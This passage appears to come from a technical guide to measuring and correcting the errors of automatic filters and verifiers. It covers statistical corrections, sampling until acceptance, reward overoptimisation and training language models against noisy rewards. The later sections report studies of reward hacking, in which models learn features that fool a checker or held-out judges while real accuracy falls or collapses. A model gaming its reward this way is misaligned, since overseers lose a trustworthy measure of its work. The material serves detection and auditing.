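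An audit of the kept pile alone shows only that 91.5% of that pile is faithful. The discarded pile could contain anywhere from 0 to 3,100 faithful summaries, so the wrong-rejection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 33%. If 91.5% of the discards were also faithful, the filter would be no better than discarding summaries at random, but the audit would give the same result.

Taking equal numbers from each pile also makes better use of the expert's time. A random sample of 400 from the whole collection would include only about 124 discards, which would raise the margin on the number of good summaries lost from 179 to 228.

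The expert's mistakes also affect the estimate. If the expert misjudges 5% of summaries in each direction, the audit of discards will find about 50 apparently faithful summaries instead of 45, and the estimated loss will be about 783. The estimate rises because the discards contain more unfaithful summaries than faithful ones.

### Looking for groups

The builder can sort the audited summaries by kind of writing. Suppose 16 of the 45 faithful discards are in non-standard English. To interpret that number, the builder also needs to count the faithful summaries in the kept sample.

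| Faithful summaries in the audit | Kept | Discarded | Estimated wrong-rejection rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-standard English | 9 | 16 | 44% | 25% to 64% |
| Standard English | 174 | 29 | 7% | 5% to 9% |

Even this small audit leaves little doubt that the filter treats the two kinds of writing differently. But it is too small to show whether the filter rejects a quarter of faithful non-standard summaries or well over half. It is far too small to show whether medical summaries in dialect fare worse than sports reports in dialect, since dividing 25 summaries by subject leaves only a handful in each group.

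The audit can miss rarer groups entirely. Suppose 1% of the faithful summaries, 70 in all, are written as lists, and the filter rejects half of them. The audit would probably include about two of the 35 rejected lists, and about one time in ten it would include none. Conversely, a builder who compares twenty kinds of writing at the 95% level should expect about one to look unusual by chance. It is safer to treat a surprising group as a lead and draw a fresh sample of that group from both piles. This takes little of the expert's time if a program can recognise the group, because the expert then reads only relevant summaries.

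### Adding many automatic verdicts to a few trusted labels

Suppose a second summariser produces 10,000 summaries, of which 60% are faithful, though the builder doesn't know that. The filter would keep 62% of the 10,000. An expert checks another 400 random summaries from the same summariser, and the filter classifies those too.

| | Filter keeps | Filter discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 220 | 24 | 244 |
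| Unfaithful | 36 | 120 | 156 |
| Total | 256 | 144 | 400 |

The expert's labels alone give an estimate of 61%, with a margin of error of almost 5 points. The filter has labeled far more examples, but its labels are biased. Statisticians have two main ways to combine such data.

Rogan and Gladen published one in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves for the share of good outputs that would produce the observed share of acceptances:

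true share = (share kept − wrong-acceptance rate) / J

In the expert's sample, the wrong-acceptance rate is 36 / 156, or 23.1%, and the wrong-rejection rate is 24 / 244, or 9.8%, so J is 0.67. The estimate is (0.62 − 0.231) / 0.67, or 58%.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses the labelled sample to measure the average error of the verdicts, then subtracts it:

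true share = share kept among all outputs − (share kept in the labelled sample − share faithful in the labelled sample)

The corrected estimate here is 62% − (64% − 61%), or 59%. The correction removes the filter's average bias, however large, so a poor filter only makes the estimate less precise.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a number λ that controls how much the verdicts count:

true share = share faithful in the labelled sample + λ × (share kept among all outputs − share kept in the labelled sample)

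Setting λ = 0 gives the expert's estimate, and λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value for these data is about 0.67.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's verdicts alone | 62% | ±1.0 |
| Expert's 400 labels alone | 61% | ±4.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 58% | ±5.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 59% | ±3.9 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±3.6 |

The estimate from the uncorrected verdicts has the narrowest margin of error, but it is the only one whose interval excludes the true value. PPI++ is as precise here as about 720 expert labels would be. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the filter, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

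This ordering holds beyond the example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless recommend Rogan-Gladen for scores given by language-model judges, while acknowledging the loss of precision. When a judge errs equally often in both directions, their formula implies that J must be above about 0.71 for the corrected score to beat the same number of human labels used alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough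 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

They prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can stay accurate when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose the builder has audited the original summariser, where the filter keeps 69% of summaries and 70% are faithful, and doesn't want to pay for new labels. Quality then drops until only 30% of the summaries are faithful, and the filter keeps 41%. Prediction-powered inference with the old correction adds one point, giving 42%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 30%, which is the true share.

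### How the corrections fail

The Rogan-Gladen correction depends on the filter's error rates staying the same, and a different summariser may change them. Suppose a summariser is faithful 60% of the time but makes subtle errors, so the filter accepts 40% of its unfaithful summaries instead of 20%. The filter keeps 70% of its summaries, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 71% faithful, which makes this summariser look slightly better than the original when it is 10 points worse.

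Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions from the academic test MMLU-Pro, the small language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Rogan-Gladen, using one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a range of 19 to 49. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its range still excluded the true difference.

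Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each system, along with the difference. A large difference is a reason for caution, but sharing error rates between systems can mislead even when the difference is small. On maths questions, the judge's two J values were close enough for the difference to be chance, and the two models were almost tied, yet Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma about 9 points behind. So a builder needs labels for each system at least once to check whether sharing error rates is safe, even though Rogan-Gladen was supposed to avoid that labelling. If a builder can get fresh labels for every system, PPI++ seems the better choice.

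Rare failures cause another problem for Rogan-Gladen. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the method to estimate how often pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a labelled sample, the automatic judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 other pairs similar, a rate of 3.2%. If the judge then calls fewer than 3.2% of new pairs similar, the formula gives a negative share, which the study replaces with zero. With three errors in 94 pairs, the true error rate could also plausibly be from under 1% to about 9%. A filter for failures that occur once in a hundred outputs would need a much larger labelled sample.

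Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of all the outputs being studied. The audit described earlier drew equal numbers from two piles of unequal size, so its labels would need weights before they could go into the formula. No formula can correct for an audit that skips the discards. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show on housing data that every method, including using the labels alone, gives biased results when the chance of having a label depends on the unseen outcome itself.

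Song and colleagues also warn against *double-dipping*, which means training the model on the same labels that later correct it. The model's errors on those labels are unusually small, so the correction is unreliable and the margin of error too narrow. A builder might do this without realizing the problem, by retraining the filter on the 400 audited summaries and then reporting its error rate on them. If labels are too scarce to set any aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes dividing them into parts, training a model on all but one part, measuring its errors on that part, and repeating this for each part. Zrnic and Candès found that this gives more precise results than permanently reserving some labels for training.

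### Testing the reasons for a score

Accurate error rates don't show why the filter rejected the 16 faithful summaries in non-standard English. The builder can use the rewriting test from the previous section to find out. Suppose 12 of the 16 pass once they are in standard English. Because these summaries were chosen for having been rejected, any rewording will push a few over the threshold. The builder should therefore also reword each summary without changing its dialect. If only three of those versions pass, dialect probably accounts for most of the difference.

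The builder should count how many keep-or-drop decisions change, as well as measuring the average change in score. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested three filters on pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, FineWeb-Edu's filter had the smallest average rise in score but still let through more rewritten pages than one of the others.

A second kind of edit changes the target property and as little else as possible. The builder takes summaries that pass, alters one date or removes one "not" in each, and counts how many the filter now rejects. The language-model judges in the first section handled harmless edits well but were poor at detecting the ones that mattered. The edits should cover several kinds of error, because a filter may reject a summary with a wrong number but pass one with a missing "not". Someone also has to check the edits. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz concede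 that their automatic rewriting must have introduced some inaccuracies. If none of 60 style edits changes a decision, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 5%.

Edits test only the features that somebody thought of. An independent reference source can expose a bias nobody suspected, so it matters who judges the audit sample. If the annotators who supplied the training labels also judge the 400 summaries, the resulting 10% and 20% measure how far the filter departs from those annotators. The health-care score in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues would have passed an audit against patients' costs.

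An expert should check the filter's most confident rejections separately. In the cost example, the lowest-scoring group contains 2,100 summaries with a 14% chance of being faithful. If the expert reads 100 of them and finds about 14 faithful, the filter is wrong about as often as its scores predict. If the expert finds 30, uncertainty can't explain the excess, and those 30 summaries are the best place to look for a shortcut. The expert should read the rejected summaries mixed with kept ones and without seeing any scores, because a reader who knows that the filter rejected a summary will look harder for errors in it.

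Finally, the builder can compare results with and without the filter. For web text, this means training one model on each version of the data, and the comparison should include unfiltered text cut at random to the size of the filtered set. For summaries, it could mean showing some readers unfiltered output. This tests directly whether the filter serves its purpose, but the result depends on what the builder measures. Nait Saada and colleagues compared classifier filtering with *importance sampling*, which selects web pages so that together they resemble the trusted collection. Models trained on the sampled pages predicted the trusted collection better, but classifier filtering did better on benchmarks, which the researchers credit to a selective effect that importance sampling lacks.

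Releasing rejected outputs also exposes readers to bad ones. If the builder released a random 2% of the discards, or 62 summaries, readers would receive about 14 faithful summaries and 48 unfaithful ones. An expert could check the same 62 without releasing them. Release makes sense mainly when an expert can't answer the question by reading, for example whether a page will help train a model.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
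|---|---|---|
| Audit of kept and discarded outputs | High error rates; large gaps between common groups | The reason for an error; rare groups; the auditors' own biases |
| Edits that change only style | Dependence on the style edited | Shortcuts nobody thought to edit; a filter that ignores content |
| Edits that change only the target property | A filter that ignores the property | A liking for some style; kinds of error the edits left out |
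| Agreement with a second independent source | Biases peculiar to the first source | Biases both sources share |
| Blind re-judging of confident rejections | Good outputs rejected for a systematic reason | Wrong acceptances; borderline mistakes |
| Results with and without the filter | A filter that doesn't improve the chosen outcome | Why it helps or harms; damage to groups too small to move the average |

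The partial-input test from the previous section adds a check on the labels themselves, before any filter exists.

If the budget is small, the audit of both piles should come first, because it supplies the wrongly rejected examples on which to try the property edits. Those edits should come next, because they take little work and few other checks would show that a faithfulness filter's decisions don't depend on the facts.

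### When no better judgement exists

Sometimes the source of the training labels is also the best judge available. For example, the three lawyers who wrote all the labels for summaries of some specialised body of law might be the only people who can check those summaries. If the filter rejects more summaries of one court's rulings, the summaries may be worse or the lawyers may be harsher on that court. More labels from the same lawyers won't show which explanation is right. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* discusses the same ambiguity in patient records and calls label bias fundamentally unobservable from such data alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistency to fill in missing outcomes. This is reasonable when consistent experts are usually right, but experts who share a prejudice can be just as consistent.

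The builder can still create pairs of summaries and know in advance how their scores should compare. For example, if a summary correctly reports that the court dismissed the appeal, changing "dismissed" to "allowed" should lower its score, even if nobody has judged whether the original summary was faithful overall. Two versions that differ only in layout should score the same. These pairs test how the filter responds to changes, but they don't give an error rate, and they cover only errors that someone knows how to plant.

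The lawyers can also judge a small sample with unlimited time, the relevant passages in front of them and the name of the court removed. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* suggests a similar, closer analysis of part of the data and a comparison with other outcomes that might reflect the same property. For the legal summaries, one such outcome might be the corrections that readers later request, although these exist only for summaries the filter kept. A slower second reading by the same people will catch carelessness and perhaps some prejudice against a court, but not a mistaken view of the law that all three hold.

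For the errors that remain, the builder can state how wrong the lawyers would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose they had judged the 200 discards and found 45 faithful. If up to 5% of those judgements were wrong, all in the same direction, the number of faithful discards could be anything from 35 to 55, and the number of good summaries lost could be from about 540 to 850, before adding the margin for sampling. No data from the lawyers can confirm the 5% assumption, so the builder should report it alongside the estimate.

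## Using the filter to select outputs or train a model

The summary filter's error rates apply to one pass through a fixed set of summaries. Some builders have the generator retry until an output passes, or train it to produce outputs that pass. Both uses increase the damage wrong acceptances can do, and training also makes wrong rejections more harmful.

### Sampling until the filter accepts

Suppose a summariser keeps rewriting a summary until the filter accepts one. Let p be the chance that any single attempt is faithful. The filter keeps 90% of faithful attempts and 20% of unfaithful ones, so the chance that the accepted summary is faithful is

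0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

This is 91% at p = 0.7 and 33% at p = 0.1, regardless of the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that something passes the filter, but they don't improve the quality of what passes.

Here, J is a poor guide to which errors to fix. Halving the wrong acceptances or eliminating the wrong rejections would raise J by the same amount, from 0.70 to 0.80. But at p = 0.1, halving the wrong acceptances raises the faithful share of accepted summaries from 33% to 50%, while eliminating the wrong rejections raises it only to 36%. The main effect of a wrong rejection is that another attempt is needed, as with Redwood's stories.

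If some documents are harder than others, extra attempts lower the average quality of the summaries readers get. Suppose p is 0.9 for 750 documents and 0.1 for another 250, so the average is still 0.7. The net benefit below counts a faithful summary as 1, an unfaithful one as −5 and no summary as 0.

| Attempts allowed | Faithful summaries | Unfaithful summaries | No summary | Net benefit (rounded) |
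|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 310 | 330 |
| 2 | 750 | 95 | 155 | 270 |
| 5 | 798 | 150 | 52 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 815 | 185 | 0 | −110 |

A single attempt is best here. Later attempts go mostly to the hard documents, where two out of three accepted summaries are unfaithful.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in computer programs. Language models wrote solutions to two sets of short coding problems, and the problems' original tests served as the filter. Much larger sets of tests then showed which accepted programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger tests more often, and for many of these models the failure rate was so high that unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

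The team also penalized each wrongly accepted program by up to eight times the benefit of a correct one. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with high penalties it could be zero. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from programming problems that had poor tests. Anyone who had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them would have seen no gap.

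This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that weak models' errors are easier to catch. They measured the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and the filter accepts 20% of its errors, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and the filter accepts 50% of its errors. If the filter accepts 90% of right answers from both, 34% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the strong model's. The filter catches a larger share of the weak model's errors, but the weak model makes so many more errors that the filter still accepts more of them.

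A stricter threshold can raise the limit. In the cost example, a threshold of 83% kept 4,900 of the 7,000 faithful summaries and 100 of the 3,000 unfaithful ones. At p = 0.1, 70% of accepted summaries would be faithful instead of 33%, but each document would need about ten attempts instead of four.

A filter's *ROC curve* plots the share of good outputs it accepts against the share of bad ones at each threshold. A builder with a large budget can keep tightening the threshold, so the limit on what the filter can achieve depends on the end of the curve where almost nothing passes. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work by Dorner and colleagues that reaches this conclusion and adds that measurements at small budgets can't predict the limit. Two filters may behave alike at ordinary thresholds even if one gives its highest scores to a few bad outputs. An audit of 200 kept summaries would include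 few with scores that high.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also accounts for the generator's *coverage*, roughly how readily it produces outputs worth selecting. Coverage matters because a filter can't select a faithful summary that the generator never writes, whatever threshold is used.

### When a higher score means a worse output

A builder can also use the filter to pick the highest-scoring of many outputs, or to train the generator to produce higher-scoring outputs. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the imitation's score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

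The curve they fitted for reinforcement learning, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it, is

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. By this formula, the gold score peaks at some distance and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, whatever the constants, so training for too long can undo the whole gain.

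The label model from earlier explains part of this. In that model, the target contributed 0.5 of the variance in the filter's score and the source effect 0.3. If both are normally distributed, selecting outputs that score one point higher raises the target by 5/8 of a point on average and the source effect by 3/8. More than a third of the apparent gain is false, but the target still improves. It would get worse only if something else happened, such as the generator producing outputs unlike any the filter learned from, where high scores no longer correlate with quality.

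*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same curve for methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known shortcut isn't enough.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the size of the labelled set, so builders can't use such a law from that study to calculate how many labels they need to delay the peak.

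### The filter as a reward

Many recent language models learn from rewards that only mark an answer as accepted or rejected. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to one question. Each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

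Suppose a share p of the answers is good and the filter makes its usual errors at random. The average reward is 0.2 + 0.7p. Relative to that average, the expected rewards are

good answer: 0.9 − (0.2 + 0.7p) = 0.7 × (1 − p)

bad answer: 0.2 − (0.2 + 0.7p) = −0.7 × p

A perfect filter would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors have multiplied both by 0.7, the filter's J. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the factor somewhat.) As long as J is positive, the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At a J of 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give bad answers.

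Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Rad and colleagues on code generation that broadly agree. In those experiments, scores also differed by the type of error, which J does not capture. With J at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors in training were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how many errors a reward can contain. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and randomly reversed some of the test results. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on questions with wrong answer keys. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used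 wrong answer keys but reached a more hopeful conclusion than Zhu and Kang.

| Study | Models and training questions | Errors | Result, compared with training without the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B; 374 Python problems | All results for a group of programs reversed at random | Within 1 point at rates up to 20%; about 2 points lower at 30%; much lower from 40% |
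| Zhu and Kang, maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; about 12,800 problems | Key replaced by one of the model's own wrong answers | 1.5 points lower with 10% of keys wrong; 9.8 lower with all wrong |
| Zhu and Kang, databases | Five larger models; 600 questions | Annotators' real mistakes, in 62% of keys | 5.7% to 12.1% lower |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models; usually 2,048 maths, science or graph problems | Key replaced by the model's most frequent wrong answer | Close in most settings up to 30%; Qwen still gained at 70% in maths and science; the rest suffered from 50% |

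At low error rates, the first two studies hardly conflict. A loss of 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong is well within the uncertainty of the Python results, which come from only 90 test problems. At an error rate of 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

The larger difference is in the kind of error. Reversing all the results for a group reverses its training signal. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel out an equal share of the correct ones, which leaves 60% of the signal on average. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time the model trained on a problem, so an error on one pass would often be corrected on another. Reversing the results for individual programs did more harm, possibly because it scrambles the comparison within a group. At a 10% rate, the final score was 0.863 (the average of only two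 runs), compared with 0.883 for reversing whole groups and 0.884 without errors.

A wrong key causes the same grading errors every time. The checker rejects every correct answer, and if the key is one of the model's own errors, the checker also accepts an answer that the model already tends to give. J is negative for that question. The maths model received 149% more reward on average from wrong keys than from correct ones, because it was already likely to give the wrong answers.

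The model trained only on wrong answer keys finished slightly below one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required layout, although by that arithmetic it should have become steadily worse. The model trained on wrong keys had probably learned the layout too, since the checker could accept only answers it could find.

Zhu and Kang also explain why some earlier work found wrong keys almost harmless. They rechecked a set of supposedly wrong keys from one such study and found that 16.4% were correct answers that the original check had wrongly rejected, so the dataset was less noisy than its makers believed.

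Rahman and colleagues used almost the same kind of error, so that can't explain their more hopeful conclusion. Part of the difference may be in how the results are described, since a result close to clean training at 30% error could still be a few points lower, and Zhu and Kang count even small drops. The model also matters. Llama's training reward in maths was nearly the same however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. After the team trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text and worked reasoning, it improved even with 70% of the keys wrong.

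### Correcting the reward

Cai and colleagues adapted the noisy-label corrections described earlier to this kind of training. With a and b again standing for the wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates, their *backward correction* replaces each reward with

(reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the summary filter, an accepted output then gets 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. Good outputs get 1 on average and bad ones get 0, as they would with a perfect filter.

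Their *forward correction* needs only b. It gives accepted outputs a weight of b and rejected ones b − 1, here 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is 0 for good outputs and −0.7 for bad ones, so the model learns by moving away from bad outputs. Either correction has to come after GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, because standardising cancels any earlier rescaling of the two reward values.

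The team trained four models using a rule-based maths checker with the forward correction, estimating b from rechecked rejections as described earlier. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone. All four models did worse when a small language model replaced the rules as the judge. With that judge, the Llama model's score fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after.

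In another test, the wrong-rejection rate depended on the answer's format. It was 5% for usual formats and 45% for riskier ones, while the wrong-acceptance rate was 20%. Uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both format groups and the simple theory therefore predicts slower learning, not a decline. Training with the forward correction raised accuracy to 31.9%. Unlike with random noise, an identical answer to the same question always got the same verdict.

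The forward correction brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO when half the answer keys were wrong, even though Zhu and Kang supplied it with the true error rate. The likely reason is that the checker rejects all correct answers to some questions and none to others, while the correction applies the 50% average to every question.

### Errors the model can learn to use

In an October 2026 preprint survey, Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by asking whether the model can learn to cause the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, although with a fixed training budget they may also leave the model less accurate. Errors tied to particular questions, such as wrong answer keys, tend to reduce accuracy gradually. The worst errors are wrong acceptances that depend on something the model can add to its answers. These can stop real progress or destroy the model's performance,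 even if they are rare at first.

The summary filter shows why a low rate offers little protection. Suppose 1% of unfaithful summaries have a feature that always gets them accepted. The overall wrong-acceptance rate rises only from 20% to 20.8%, which an audit of 400 summaries couldn't detect. But if the average reward is 0.69, an unfaithful summary with the feature scores 0.31 above average, while a faithful one scores 0.21 above average. Training therefore reinforces the feature more strongly than faithfulness.

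In a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, which the survey describes, one such feature cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the model never adopted it. The outcome depended on how much extra reward the feature brought and how often the model produced it before training.

Some systematic wrong acceptances don't spread like this. In another study in the survey, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on separate tests. The wrong acceptances didn't become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the model didn't learn a general way to cause them.

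The reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. A larger model might find errors that these models missed.

### What wrong rejections teach

If a builder samples summaries until one passes the filter, another summary soon replaces any that the filter wrongly rejects. If the builder uses the filter to train a model, a wrong rejection also makes the model less likely to write similar summaries.

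The summary filter rejects 45% of faithful summaries in non-standard English, so their average reward is 0.55. If the group average is 0.69, these summaries score 0.14 below it, and training discourages them even though they are faithful. The penalty grows as the summariser improves, reaching 0.35 when the group average is 0.9.

The summariser will probably stop writing in the dialect. With few dialect summaries left to reject, the filter will seem to improve, because its overall wrong-rejection rate will fall towards the 7% rate for standard English. To notice the loss of dialect, a builder has to compare how common each kind of writing was before and after training.

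Gupta and Joshi report that a model changed the form of its answers this way. A checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. The answers could still be correct, but they would be less useful to a reader who wanted English.

Wrong rejections can also keep the model from learning anything from a question, because if the checker rejects every answer in a group, none is above average. This is most likely on hard questions. According to the survey, verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' work rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

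### Drift as the generator changes

Even a carefully measured error rate can go out of date when the model being filtered changes. The verifier described in the first section caught 68% of a weak model's wrong maths answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If it accepts 90% of right answers from both, its J is 0.58 on the weak model and 0.07 on the strong one, so as a reward it would supply about an eighth as much signal for the strong model as for the weak one.

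The same change also makes predictions about selection unreliable. If the strong model is right 80% of the time, a builder relying on the old 68% would expect 92% of accepted answers to be right. The true figure would be 81%, only one percentage point better than using no filter.

Harder problems don't seem to explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues found no clear relation between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers caught. A stronger verifier may not help much. With strong generators, GPT-4o sometimes improved results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither improved them much.

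This study compared separate models, so it doesn't prove that a verifier gets worse as a single model trains. Gupta and Joshi treat that as a hypothesis for verifiers with an answer key, but they cite signs of it in other settings. In one study, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend. In another study, a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards themselves kept rising.

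### Auditing during training

A builder who trains against a filter should therefore repeat the audit of both piles on the current model's outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates at the start and end of training, and recording a trusted measure alongside the training reward.

That measure should not be used in training. In one run by Plesner and colleagues, a small language model judged whether programs would pass their tests. The rewards it gave kept rising while the programs' actual test results peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. If the team hadn't run the tests separately, they would have seen only the rising rewards.

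For the summary filter, the separate measure could be an expert's reading of 200 random summaries from each saved version of the summariser. Suppose the filter's acceptance rate rises from 69% to 85%. If the filter's error rates hadn't changed, (0.85 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 93%, of the summaries would be faithful. If the expert finds that 75% are faithful, with a margin of error of 6 points, training has raised the summariser's acceptance rate more than its faithfulness.

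Mixing the trusted measure into the reward may help, but it's expensive. In the study by Egashira and colleagues, using a trusted reward at every tenth step meant that progress was delayed rather than stopped. Preventing collapse required a trusted reward at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that fooled the checker. Once the model trains on the trusted measure, that measure is also no longer an independent check.

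A second language model may not be independent enough to serve as the separate measure. The survey describes a study in which models trained against one set of language-model judges learned to write answers that also fooled the judge held out for evaluation. A person checking summaries against their sources is less likely to share the filter's weaknesses.

A model's benchmark score can rise even if the filter taught it nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. A builder can check for this by training once with random rewards and testing on questions written after the model's training data was collected.

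Using the separate measure to choose between saved versions also makes it less independent. If the builder picks the version with the best result out of twenty, that result will be partly luck. The expert should read a fresh sample from the chosen version before anyone reports how faithful it is.
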